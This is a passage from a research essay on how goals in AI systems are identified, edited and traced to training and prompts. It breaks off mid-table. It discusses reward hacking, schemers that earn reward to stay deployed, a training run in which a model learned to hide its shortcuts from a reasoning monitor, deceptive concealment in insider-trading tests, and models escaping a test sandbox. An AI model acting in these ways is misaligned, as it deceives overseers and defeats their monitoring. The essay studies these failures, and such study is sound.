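Suppose a robot mouse stands between two squares, one with cheese and one with water, and a light signals which to fetch. Let the goal $G$ be $+1$ for cheese and $-1$ for water. Let $L$ be $+1$ if the cheese is on the right and $-1$ if it is on the left. In the high-level model, the mouse's choice is $D := G \times L$, where $+1$ means right and $-1$ means left.

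The network has two hidden units, which mix the light $g$ with the location $l$:

$$h_1 = g + l, \qquad h_2 = g - l$$

The mouse goes right if $|h_1| > |h_2|$ and left otherwise, which is the correct choice for all four inputs. Neither unit alone represents the goal, which is $(h_1+h_2)/2$. The location is $(h_1-h_2)/2$. Geiger and colleagues allow for variables spread across units by letting the experimenter translate the activations into new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and translate back.

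In the base run, the light signals cheese and the cheese is on the right, so the units are $(2, 0)$ and the mouse goes right. In the source run, the light signals water and the water is on the right, so the units are $(-2, 0)$ and the mouse again goes right. If we take the goal from the source run and keep the location from the base run, the units become $(0, -2)$ and the mouse goes left, where the water is in the base run. The network matches the high-level model for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so the accuracy is 100%.

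This pair of inputs is a good test because the mouse went right in both runs, so copying a stored decision from the source would have left it going right. Copying only $h_1$ would also have left it going right, which shows that $h_1$ alone is not the goal.

### Decoding, changing and pursuing

People who say that a network "represents a goal" may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

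| Claim | Evidence needed | What could be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the goal can be decoded | A classifier predicts the goal from activations in new situations | Nothing, but the network may never use the information |
| Changing the representation changes behaviour | Edits change the behaviour as predicted, and random edits of the same size do not | Damage to the network, or a copied action |
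| The representation works as an objective | With the representation set to each goal, the network's choices suit that goal as circumstances change | A stored plan that happens to suit the situations tested |

If the mouse's network had an extra unit that copied the light but connected to nothing, a classifier could read the goal from it perfectly, but changing it would not affect the mouse's behaviour. If another unit stored the decision to go left, changing it would change the behaviour, but the mouse would keep going left after someone moved the water to the right. By contrast, when the experimenter sets the goal coordinate to water, the mouse follows the water. As long as the representation holds a given value, the objective that value stands for should be robust, in the previous section's sense, over a stated family of interventions.

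The ambiguity between goals and beliefs remains even here. Since $D = G \times L$, reversing the mouse's goal has the same effect on its choice as reversing its belief about where the cheese is. We can label the two coordinates only because we know that one normally responds to the light and the other to the cheese.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses similar criteria for representation in general. An internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The last condition suits beliefs better than goals. The mouse can be wrong about where the cheese is, but its goal can be wrong in this sense only if the goal is meant to match something else, such as the light.

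### Reading goals from activations

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) used sparse rewards in its behavioural test. It also made an early attempt to detect goal-directedness inside a network. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, this method trains a classifier on activations from networks trained with sparse or dense objectives, and treats sparse objectives as the mark of goal-directedness.

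Reward sparsity is a poor proxy for whether a network has learned a goal, because it describes only the training objective. Potential shaping can turn a sparse reward for reaching the cheese into a dense one that rewards every step towards it, without changing the optimal policy. A network trained on the dense reward may pursue the cheese just as strongly, and one trained on the sparse reward may have learned only a fixed route, or nothing at all. A classifier that separates the two groups might therefore be detecting some other effect of training.

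Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may not lie wholly inside the system. A mouse could search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, and whether its goal is cheese would then depend partly on its surroundings. They also cite research on real mice whose neurons tracked progress through a task instead of a particular goal. A network could likewise pursue an outcome without any activation that represents it.

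*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* asks more specific questions of GPT-OSS-20B in the grid task described earlier, where the model moves towards a square marked G. The grids came in five sizes and six densities of wall, and the model wrote out some reasoning before each move. The researchers recorded activations at the last three tokens before this reasoning and at three tokens after it, in layers 7, 15 and 23. (A token is a unit of text, and each cell of the grid was one token.)

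Classifiers trained on these activations predicted what each cell contained. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear classifier was right for 39.1% of cells and a small neural network for 75.7%, so the model apparently encodes the grid non-linearly. The neural network classifier found the goal's cell between 83% and 99% of the time, depending on grid size, but also labelled neighbouring cells as the goal. Its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal's true position. Walls were harder to recover.

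The classifier's overall accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, but the accuracy of a decoder predicting the model's next move from its activations rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best result for predicting all of the first five moves was 7.3%, using activations from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers worried that a large decoder might solve the maze by itself, so they tried several sizes. The largest was not consistently the best, which is some evidence against this.

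These results support the first claim, but only for the goal's location. In every run, the model's task was to reach G, so the classifiers had no variation in the objective to learn from. They recovered something closer to a belief about the grid than an objective.

The researchers also tried to change the model's moves. They paired 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal and had no best move in common, and kept the pairs where the model chose well on both grids. They copied activations from one run into the other at all the grid's tokens, at only the changed cells, or at the tokens just before or after the reasoning. Copying one layer at a time never changed the predicted move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the answer. In a control where both grids had the same best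 move, copying left the move unchanged in all 144 cases.

The successful edits give little evidence about how the model represents its goal, because copying every layer at the last token transfers a nearly finished decision, and copying every layer across the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The researchers suggest that the relevant information is spread over many layers, but they do not establish a causal link between the decoded map and the model's behaviour.

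### Swapping a robot's goal

Perales Valdes and Garg (2026), in *Editing the Goal*, had more success with π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated scene, the instruction tells the robot to take the bowl on the stove and put it on a plate, while an identical bowl sits on a wooden cabinet. The researchers changed the activations at the word "stove" without changing the instruction.

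To do this, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. They switched off the features most specific to "stove" and switched on those for "wooden cabinet". With 16 features per word, edited at the first layer, the robot completed the cabinet task in 20 out of 20 runs, the same as when it was told to do that task. Switching on random features instead never redirected it. Switching off the original word's features alone redirected at most one run in 20 in the five scenes where this kind of swap worked best, so the robot was not just falling back on the other bowl.

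In one set of tasks, the robot succeeded in 61 of 100 runs with no instruction, so Perales Valdes and Garg used only scenes where it did badly without one.

In the mirror-image scene, where the robot had to switch from the cabinet to the stove, the same kind of swap worked in 8 of 20 runs with 16 features per word and in all 20 with a larger set. With a different type of autoencoder, even random swaps redirected the robot in up to 17 of 20 runs in one scene. These random swaps were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the real difference between the words, so a change in behaviour was weak evidence that the chosen features mattered.

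A simpler edit, adding the average difference between the two words' activations to the original activations, worked about as well. It redirected 5 to 9 runs out of 10 at its natural size and 8 to 10 at twice that size, while random vectors of the same length redirected none. The researchers also tested how deep in the network they could redirect the system by replacing activations directly. Replacing only the goal word's activations worked up to layer 6 when the instructions differed in an object's location, and up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to fetch. Also replacing the activations for the camera tokens and the rest of the instruction worked up to layer 13. This suggests that the camera tokens carry much of the information about what to fetch by the middle layers.

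This is strong evidence for the second claim. It also partly supports the third, because the robot made a whole sequence of movements suited to its new target. Moving the bowls after the swap would be a stricter test. But the edits worked best just after the word entered the network, so they were much like changing the instruction. They changed a goal that came from the instruction, and did not identify an objective learned in training, such as a disposition to follow instructions.

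*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a related result for four robot policies, including π0.5. When the researchers replaced the instruction with filler words, editing one layer was enough to restore the choice of goal. They computed the edit from runs in the same scene with the original instruction, and the filler prompt contained no competing instruction.

The size of an edit also calls for caution in language models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies vectors added to a model's activations to make it perform a particular task. In the two models tested, these vectors were tens of times as large as the changes that occur naturally. In one model, a vector for a different task, scaled to the same size, shifted the answer about as much as the target task's vector. Copying the natural activation for the target task into one layer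 had almost no effect in either model. An added vector can therefore produce the desired answer without recreating the representation the model would normally use.

### Can a flexible map find a goal anywhere?

An alignment involves choosing a map from activations to high-level variables, and a sufficiently flexible map may itself perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. For example, a second mouse's network could be a lookup table with four hidden units, one for each combination of light and location. Each unit pushes the output toward left or right by a fixed amount, and the mouse behaves exactly like the first. A flexible map can read the goal and location from whichever unit is on. "Swapping the goal" then means turning that unit off and turning on the one for the new combination. All 16 interchange interventions succeed, although the network only stores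 four answers.

No linear map can do this. After a linear swap, the output is the sum of two numbers, one that depends on the source and one that depends on the base. Changing the goal from cheese to water would have to shift this sum left when the cheese is on the right and right when the cheese is on the left, but the source contributes the same amount in both cases.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If the map is unrestricted, *any* algorithm that solves a task will pass interchange intervention tests as an abstraction of *any* network that solves it. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that, for every layer and every output, some state of the layer produces that output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable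 order, to hold the algorithm's variables. The layers of a language model roughly meet these conditions. If the theorem applies, a perfect alignment with a goal variable is no evidence that the network has a goal.

Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than their theorem, because the maps also fitted networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one gave something to the other, and a language model has to name the recipient. They tested an algorithm with one internal variable, which represents the order of the names. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights.

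One reply is to restrict the maps. For the largest model in that experiment, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and its accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. A flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps seem to track what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. Using only linear maps could also miss a real representation. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear classifier recovered the contents of only about half as many cells as a non-linear one.

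Testing the map on new cases is a more general safeguard. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even a contrived map shows how to control a network in principle, but they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in cases not used to find the map. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task.

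The new cases need to include features absent from the data used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on ordinary test sentences but failed when those sentences used names absent from the maps' training data. For a goal variable, researchers could fit the map using some goals and layouts, freeze it, and then swap goals in layouts with new positions and obstacles. The lookup-table mouse would fail if someone added a third square, because it has no entry for cheese there. Researchers can also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, where finding a goal would show that the goal came from the map.

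## How training and prompts cause an objective

Overwriting the goal coordinate in the robot mouse's network changed where the mouse went, so the coordinate was a cause of the mouse's behavior. It was also an effect of the light, which set its value on each run, and of the network's weights, which made it respond to the light. A language model's objective in a given conversation likewise depends on the prompt and on the weights that training produced. To explain where an objective came from, we need a causal graph with arrows leading into the objective.

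### The behavioural selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, draw such a graph for reinforcement learning. It starts with a *cognitive pattern*, which is any computation inside the network that influences its actions. A pattern can be as narrow as "if there is rubbish ahead, grab it". It can also be a *motivation*, which favours whatever actions the network expects to lead to some outcome X. The pattern affects actions, actions affect reward, and reward determines how training changes the network. In the simplest algorithms, training reinforces actions in proportion to the reward they earned, and so strengthens the patterns that favoured them:

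$$\text{influence now} \to \text{actions} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence later}$$

The graph has no loop because influence now and influence later are separate variables. A pattern is "selected" if its influence grows.

One way to measure influence is to remove the pattern and see how much the action probabilities change. If $\pi$ is the normal policy in context $x$ and $\pi_{-c}$ is the policy without pattern $c$, then

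$$\text{Influence}(c; x) = \sum_a \pi_{-c}(a \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{-c}(a \mid x)}{\pi(a \mid x)}$$

If a robot grabs rubbish 90% of the time with the pattern and 50% without it, the influence is 0.51. If removing the pattern makes no difference, the influence is zero. Mallen and Shlegeris offer this measure only as an illustration, because "removing" a pattern could mean setting some weights to zero or deleting a direction in the activations, and neither clearly isolates anything meaningful.

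Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Some of the tests are faulty. The graph continues past training, because a pattern that earns high reward has more influence in deployment, when the agent does real work, and can then affect the world in the long run:

$$\text{actions} \to \text{tests, reward-model score} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{long-run outcomes}$$

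One can predict whether training will select a motivation to pursue X by finding X in the causal graph and checking whether pursuing it also raises the motivation's influence. For example, an agent may want the reward recorded in its log files to be high. Whether training strengthens this motivation depends on what the agent can do. If its best option is to pass tests, it also earns real reward, and training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log files directly, doing so raises the recorded number but not the reward that training uses, so training does not strengthen the motivation.

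### A small difference in reward, repeated

Suppose the coding agent has two patterns and follows one of them on each task. The honest pattern writes what the user asked for and earns an average reward of 0.90. The test-passing pattern also satisfies the faulty tests and earns 0.92. In a simple model of training, each update multiplies a pattern's weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is its average reward and $\eta$ is the step size. If $p_t$ is the proportion of tasks on which the agent follows the test-passing pattern after $t$ updates, then

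$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \eta\,t\,(0.92 - 0.90)$$

If $\eta = 1$ and the test-passing pattern starts with a 1% share, its share reaches 50% after about 230 updates and 99% after about 460, so a difference that would be hard to notice on any one task almost eliminates the honest pattern.

A basic policy-gradient algorithm is slower at first, because it rarely reinforces a pattern that the agent rarely uses. With the same step size, raising the pattern's use from 1% to 50% would take about 5,400 updates. The algorithm can't reinforce a pattern that the agent never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think this is why many current models finish training without some reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that would have increased their reward.

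### Motivations that earn the same reward

Several very different motivations can lead to the highest possible reward in the coding agent's graph. *Fitness-seekers* want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, and another is the influence-seeker, which wants to keep its influence over what the AI does in deployment.

*Schemers* have goals that being selected would help them achieve. For example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs influence in deployment to make them, so it earns high reward in training to gain that influence. Almost any long-term goal could lead an AI to do this. The goal may also vary with context. Mallen and Shlegeris cite Claude 3 Opus, which schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for harmlessness in others.

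*Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives that together earn high reward on the training tasks. The coding agent might have one drive to pass tests and another to get high scores from the reward model. Some drives are active only in certain contexts. For example, Anthropic trained a model that tried to hack its reward when it wrote code but behaved well in chat. A kludge can also include fixed rules and habits, so the graph covers systems that are hardly goal-directed.

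Whenever the reward is flawed, this list does not include what the developers intended. The honest pattern loses 0.02 per task because it fails the faulty tests. Developers can repair the tests, or they can use *inoculation prompting*, which means instructing the agent during training to pass every test, including faulty ones. Following instructions then earns full reward, so training no longer discourages it.

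All these motivations produce the same behaviour in training, apart from mistakes, so developers need other situations to tell them apart. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an *honest test*, developers credibly offer high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows the developers will then try to train this tendency away. An influence-seeker refuses because it wants to stay deployed, and a schemer has the same reason to refuse. To distinguish those two, developers need an opportunity that would serve a long-term goal but put influence at risk, such as a chance to copy the AI's weights to another computer. A schemer might take it, but an influence-seeker has no reason to.

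Højmark and colleagues' findings on o3 checkpoints are consistent with a pattern sensitive to the grader gaining influence during training, but a schemer would also care what the grader rewards, so these results don't rule out scheming. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking.

### Priors

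If two patterns earn the same reward, the last term in the equation above is zero, and their relative influence stays at its initial value. Mallen and Shlegeris use *prior* for everything other than selection that affects how likely a motivation is. They compare their model to Bayesian inference, in which the final odds depend on both the prior odds and the evidence.

The priors favour different motivations. A single general motivation may take fewer parameters to store than a long list of drives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more possible long-term goals than ways to want reward, which favours schemers. But a reward-seeker is faster than a schemer because it doesn't have to work out that earning reward serves its goal, and kludges are faster still. A schemer that only earns reward in training might lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

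The argument from the number of goals is the weakest of these. One commenter objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which solutions neural networks tend to learn. Training also produces programs that work, even though far more of the possible programs fail.

The text a network learns from before reinforcement learning also affects its objective. Networks first learn to imitate human writing (pretraining), then to imitate chosen examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and finally to earn reward (reinforcement learning). An interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested how much the early stages contribute. The team applied Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, then compared them with the production models. The tests included moral dilemmas, harmful requests, a coding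 task on which models could cheat, and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions of each model scored very similarly.

The team had not expected this result and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models. It is good evidence that reinforcement learning did not cause most of the safety-relevant behaviour they measured in Gemini. It is weaker evidence about motivations, because different motivations can lead to the same score. It also does not show what gave the fine-tuning examples their character. If an earlier model wrote some of them, fine-tuning could have passed on the effects of the rewards used to train that model.

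### What the selection model leaves out

The most important omission is reflection. Oliver Habryka, in a comment on the original post, expected it to be one of the main influences on the motivations of powerful AIs. People's values change when they think about them or argue with others, even without a reward. Mallen agreed in May 2026 that reflection might even be the dominant cause, and expected motivations to keep changing after deployment as AIs gain better memory and more ways to communicate with each other.

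Mallen also acknowledged that the model leaves out many of the concrete paths by which a motivation can form. The order of events may matter. If the coding agent tries a crude reward hack early on, gets caught, and stops trying anything similar, it may never discover a subtle version that would have gone unpunished. In the two-pattern example, the early penalty would have reduced the test-passing pattern's share to nearly zero, and a later advantage of 0.02 would barely have raised it. If training often works like this, a graph of one typical task will predict the final motivation poorly.

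Developers also select models by inspecting them before release, and may retrain or abandon a model if they dislike what they find. This adds a causal path to deployment that does not go through reward. A strict reward-seeker may fail this inspection, but a competent schemer is less likely to, because it aims to be released. Repeated inspection can therefore favour either the intended motivation or a well-hidden unintended one, depending on how well developers can tell them apart.

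Another long-standing problem is separating an agent's goals from its beliefs. If an agent loses reward for refusing to satisfy a faulty test, training could make it want to satisfy faulty tests, or could equally make it believe that its developers want it to. These explanations predict different behaviour if the developers later convince the agent that they don't want it to satisfy faulty tests.

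One commenter argued that the most promising ways to shape motivations hardly fit the model, because companies now train AI systems on written descriptions of their intended character. Mallen replied that this is also selection, through a more complicated mechanism. That reply makes the model more general but less informative. The model's definition of motivation has the same weakness as the bottle cap's behavioural objective, since any behaviour fits some collection of context-dependent drives. The model makes real predictions only when someone specifies the candidate motivations and the selection process in advance.

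### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A training accident at Google shows selection acting on one narrow pattern. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

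Let $H$ be whether a solution takes a shortcut, $M$ whether the reasoning mentions it, and $R$ the reward. The graph is

$$H \to M, \qquad H \to R, \qquad M \to R$$

The arrow from $M$ to $R$ is the accidental one. Suppose an honest solution earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and mentioning the shortcut lowers the reward by 0.5. Shortcuts the model mentions then earn 0.5, less than the honest solution, so the penalty discourages them. But shortcuts it doesn't mention still earn 1, so selection favours them most. Without this arrow, shortcuts would earn 1 whether or not the model mentioned them, and selection would not push the model to mention them more or less often.

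Google had a comparison close to this. In a similar run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly strong evidence that the direct effect of $M$ on $R$ caused the decline, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

The 61% figure measures the change in vocabulary, not the change in how many shortcuts the model openly took. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

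None of this shows that the model acquired an objective of hiding its shortcuts. A habit of avoiding certain words would earn the same reward, even if the model had no idea that a reader might object. Training caused the concealment in either case, but only a model with the objective would look for new ways to hide its shortcuts when the old ones stopped working.

### Tracing an objective to its source

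Prompts can also cause objectives, so it is hard to tell what a suggestive transcript shows about the model itself. Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with a program that flips two coins. The first determines whether it prints that it will trade on inside information, and the second determines whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and keep quiet. This output looks deceptive even though the program did not choose silence for its effect on anyone.

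Shkolnikov separates four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before:

1. The model produced a misleading output.
2. The model preferred that output, meaning that it gave it a higher probability than the truthful alternative before sampling.
3. The benefit of misleading someone contributed to that preference.
4. The objective or strategy behind it originated in the model.

The difference between the first two claims is easy to demonstrate. Gemma and Qwen, the two open models from the insider-trading experiments, read an equipment log and answered yes-or-no questions about it. Under the normal sampling rule, the false answer was possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. About one in five answers sampled in those cases was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher probability. When Shkolnikov had a random selector outside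 the model pick the answer, the selector picked the false one about 53% of the time.

Asking a model afterwards why it did something does not establish the cause. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". At that point every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When asked later what they had chosen, the models still named an option, and their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt had told them that their secret choice was option 8, they gave that answer a probability of about 99.9%. They can therefore retain a secret choice that exists, but they also report choices they never made. Their explanations matched whichever option they had just named. A model's account of its own motive could likewise be an invention that fits the transcript.

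The insider-trading experiments provided some evidence for the third claim, since both models favoured concealment more when the manager did not already know about the tip. For the fourth, Shkolnikov compared three versions of the prompt. The first gave the model only its role as Alpha, the trading system. The second added the objective of preserving the gains from the trade and the information that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. The third also supplied the tactic of telling the manager that the trade came from public analysis.

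Supplying the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with supplying only the objective and circumstances. Letting the models reason first did not remove the difference. Many pieces of reasoning stated the answer before Shkolnikov measured the preference, so he cut each one off before the answer. The differences were still 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one was not preregistered.

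Giving these models a motive to conceal had much less effect than giving them the plan. They may still have worked out the plan themselves, because a model could see that concealment would protect the gains and yet prefer to be honest. The plan may also have had more effect because it was an instruction, and models learn to follow instructions. Concealment in the first version, where the prompt gave no objective, would not have shown that the objective came from the model, since it could have come from stories about traders in the pretraining text.

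Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments establishes the fourth claim, and he knows of no other experiment that does. He applies the same standard to an incident in July 2026, when models taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolation and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the model until it met a stopping condition. He considers the incident strong evidence of dangerous capability but not of malicious agency. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, traces the same incident to training, which can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles if breaking them earns more reward on average, even after penalties.

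#### Can an objective originate in a model?

Both explanations of the incident could be right, because a prompt and a training process can each be necessary. Suppose a model conceals information in 5% of runs with ordinary training and a neutral prompt. Training on stories about crooked traders raises the rate to 10%, and so does a prompt that assigns the model the role of a trader, but the two together raise it to 60%. Removing either one then lowers the rate by 50 points, although the two together added only 55. There is therefore no uniquely correct way to divide the 55 points between training and the prompt.

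Shkolnikov's fourth claim is that training and inputs determine a model's responses, apart from random sampling, so an objective supplied from outside can always explain them. If this rules out an objective of the model's own, it does so for every possible model, and no experiment could change the conclusion. It would also rule out his own examples of agency, bacteria and the Venus flytrap, because evolution supplied their objectives. People's aims also have outside causes, including their genes and upbringing. The requirement that an objective have no outside causes is therefore clear but useless for telling systems apart.

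A more useful test is whether the objective stays the same when the prompt and surrounding software change. If it does, we can attribute it to the weights, in the sense that it is robust over a stated family of prompts. Shkolnikov attributes the pursuit of a task to the software if the model stops once researchers remove the software that keeps prompting it. But he doesn't count it as evidence for the weights if the model continues alone, because language models keep producing text until they generate an end marker. This is a fair objection to relying on persistence alone, but it is weaker if the model keeps adapting its actions to the same outcome as circumstances change.

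Training can also produce an objective that nobody supplied. The CoinRun agent learned to go right because of where the coins were placed, but no person had chosen that objective and no instruction contained it. This is probably what most people fear when they worry about an AI with goals of its own. It is much harder to show that nobody supplied a language model's objective, because pretraining text describes almost every objective a person has ever had. Researchers would have to train a model without the relevant text, or at least skip a stage of training as the Google DeepMind team did, and see whether the objective still appeared.

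Where an objective that nobody specified came from also depends on what we count as the system. It arose inside the system if we include the training process, as Kenton and colleagues do, but came from outside if we count only the finished weights.

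## Where one agent ends and another begins

What we count as the system affects which objective it seems to have, as well as where that objective came from. In *actor-critic* training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor adjusts its policy towards actions that the critic scores highly. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is a high score from the critic, but the two treated as one system have reward as their objective.

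### The actor-critic puzzle

Kenton and colleagues model a single round of this. Suppose an actor and a critic control the robot mouse on the ice, where moves succeed 75% of the time and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The actor chooses an action $A$, which leads to a position $S$ and then a reward $R$ of 1 for cheese. The critic's output $Q$ is a pair of scores, one for left and one for right. The actor's utility is the score of the action it took, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when that score matches the reward. The arrows are

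$$A \to S \to R \to W, \qquad A \to Y \leftarrow Q, \qquad Y \to W$$

Once the critic has learned the odds, it scores right at 0.70 and left at 0.30, so the actor goes right. There is no arrow from $Q$ to $A$ because the actor does not use the scores during a round. It has adapted to them over many earlier rounds, so its dependence on the critic appears as a mechanism edge, $\tilde Q \to \tilde A$.

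In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to incentive analysis in private correspondence, which Kenton and colleagues report. It seems reasonable to model the actor as an ordinary chance variable and the critic as the only agent. The only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility is then $Q \to Y \to W$. Under the test that Everitt and colleagues proved, an instrumental control incentive on a variable requires such a path through that variable, and this path includes neither the position nor the reward. The analysis therefore implies that the system has no incentive to influence where the mouse ends up. This is wrong, because if someone moves the cheese to the left and training continues, the mouse will start going left.

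Kenton and colleagues reply that the critic-only diagram is a modelling mistake, which their discovery algorithm would catch. If an experimenter swaps the critic's two scores, the actor changes its policy, so the actor is making a decision too. If the experimenter moves the cheese but holds the scores fixed, the actor does not respond. If the scores are not held fixed, the critic responds to the move by changing them. The algorithm therefore finds two agents, an actor with utility $Y$ and a critic with utility $W$.

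This corrects the diagram but leaves the question about incentives open, because the tests cover only one agent with one decision. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and Hammond and colleagues hope that their causal games will provide the basis for one. For now, Kenton and colleagues offer a coarser diagram, $A \to S \to R$, which leaves out the critic and has a single agent with reward as its utility. The usual test then correctly allows an incentive to influence the position. Leventov, who criticised the paper in the online discussion, also prefers a single agent, but would treat the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the action. Kenton and colleagues do not explain why leaving out the critic is acceptable when demoting the actor was a mistake.

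### When several agents act as one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen and colleagues treat a group as one agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent replaces the group, correctly predicts what the group does under interventions.

The first step is to define an individual agent. A *rationality relation* lists, for every setting of the other mechanisms, the policies that an agent with a given utility might adopt. Under *best response*, these are the policies with the highest expected utility in that setting. A variable is an agent, relative to a utility and a rationality relation, if its policy is on the list in every setting. An agent is *non-trivial* if its behaviour varies with its surroundings. This condition excludes a rock but not a mechanism that changes for reasons unrelated to any goal, because a constant utility is consistent with that behaviour too. A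 claim of agency is therefore informative only if it names a utility that is not constant.

The second ingredient is *mechanised abstraction*. Like the abstraction used to study the inside of a network, it matches a detailed model $\mathcal M$ with a simpler one $\mathcal M^*$, using a map $\tau$ for values and a map $\omega$ for interventions. Here the interventions are on mechanisms, so agents can adapt to them. For every intervention $\tilde y$ that $\omega$ covers, the two models must give the same distribution over the simpler model's variables:

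$$P_{\mathcal M;\,\tilde y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{\mathcal M^*;\,\omega(\tilde y)}\big(V^*\big)$$

The abstraction is *strong* if every possible setting of a mechanism in the simple model corresponds to some setting in the detailed one.

For the actor and critic, let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to the right-hand square, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the probabilities of reward in the right and left squares. An accurate critic gives action $a$ the score

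$$Q(a) = s_a r_1 + (1-s_a)\,r_0$$

which is the expected reward for that action. The actor picks the action with the higher score, so it picks the one with the higher expected reward, whatever the ice and the cheese are like. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse diagram is a strong mechanised abstraction of the two-agent model, and that its one agent best-responds with reward as its utility. The critic-only diagram has no such justification, because it treats the actor's policy as fixed when moving the cheese would change it.

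The proof assumes that the critic is accurate about both actions, but the critic's utility depends only on its score for the action taken. If the actor never tried going left, the critic could keep underrating that action after the cheese had moved, and the pair would miss the cheese. A trained actor can also diverge from its critic in new situations, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran through the end wall.

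#### When no higher-level agent can emerge

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a high-level decision cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of the detailed mechanisms behind it ever responds to a change in another mechanism. This holds if the abstraction is strong and the translation loses no information about the decision's direct causes.

A thermostat shows why the information matters. It always switches the heater on below 18°C, but its owner's log records any temperature under 20°C only as "cool". In a hard winter, 90% of the cool readings might be below 18°C, and in a mild one 30%. The log would then show the heater running on those shares of cool readings, so the thermostat's policy would seem to adapt to the climate even though its rule never changes. Testing for a terminal edge would avoid this mistake, because the apparent policy would vary with the climate even if the heater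 had no effect on the room.

Whether the theorem rules out a collective agent made of frozen language models depends on the convention for prompts. If the information about consequences in a model's prompt counts as part of its policy, as with $\pi_c$ earlier, then its mechanism responds to its surroundings and the theorem does not apply. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could support safety methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Debate relies on the systems being opponents, and could fail if they acted as one agent with some other goal.

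### Countries as agents

A group may behave only approximately like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues measure how closely in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has the utility

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2$$

where $q_c$ is the country's pollution and $Q_W$ is the world total. Citizens gain from some pollution at home but suffer from the total. Each country sets its level by a vote, and the outcome is an equilibrium among all the citizens. The interventions lower individual citizens' $a_{ci}$, as a tax or a campaign might.

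In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form. A neural network learns how changes in citizens' preferences alter the country's. The researchers trained it on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its pre-intervention levels.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
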